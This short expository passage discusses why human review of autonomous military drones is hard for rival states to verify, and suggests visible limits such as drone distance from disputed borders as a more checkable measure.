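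National laws do not bind foreign rivals, and it is very difficult for armed forces to verify that their rivals keep human review. Inspectors can count missile silos from satellite pictures, but a drone that waits for human approval looks the same as one that does not. No government is likely to show an enemy its targeting logs. Rival states could more easily verify limits on things they can see, such as how close armed drones may come to a disputed border. Such a limit would not restore human review, but it would give leaders more time to intervene if the software made a mistake.
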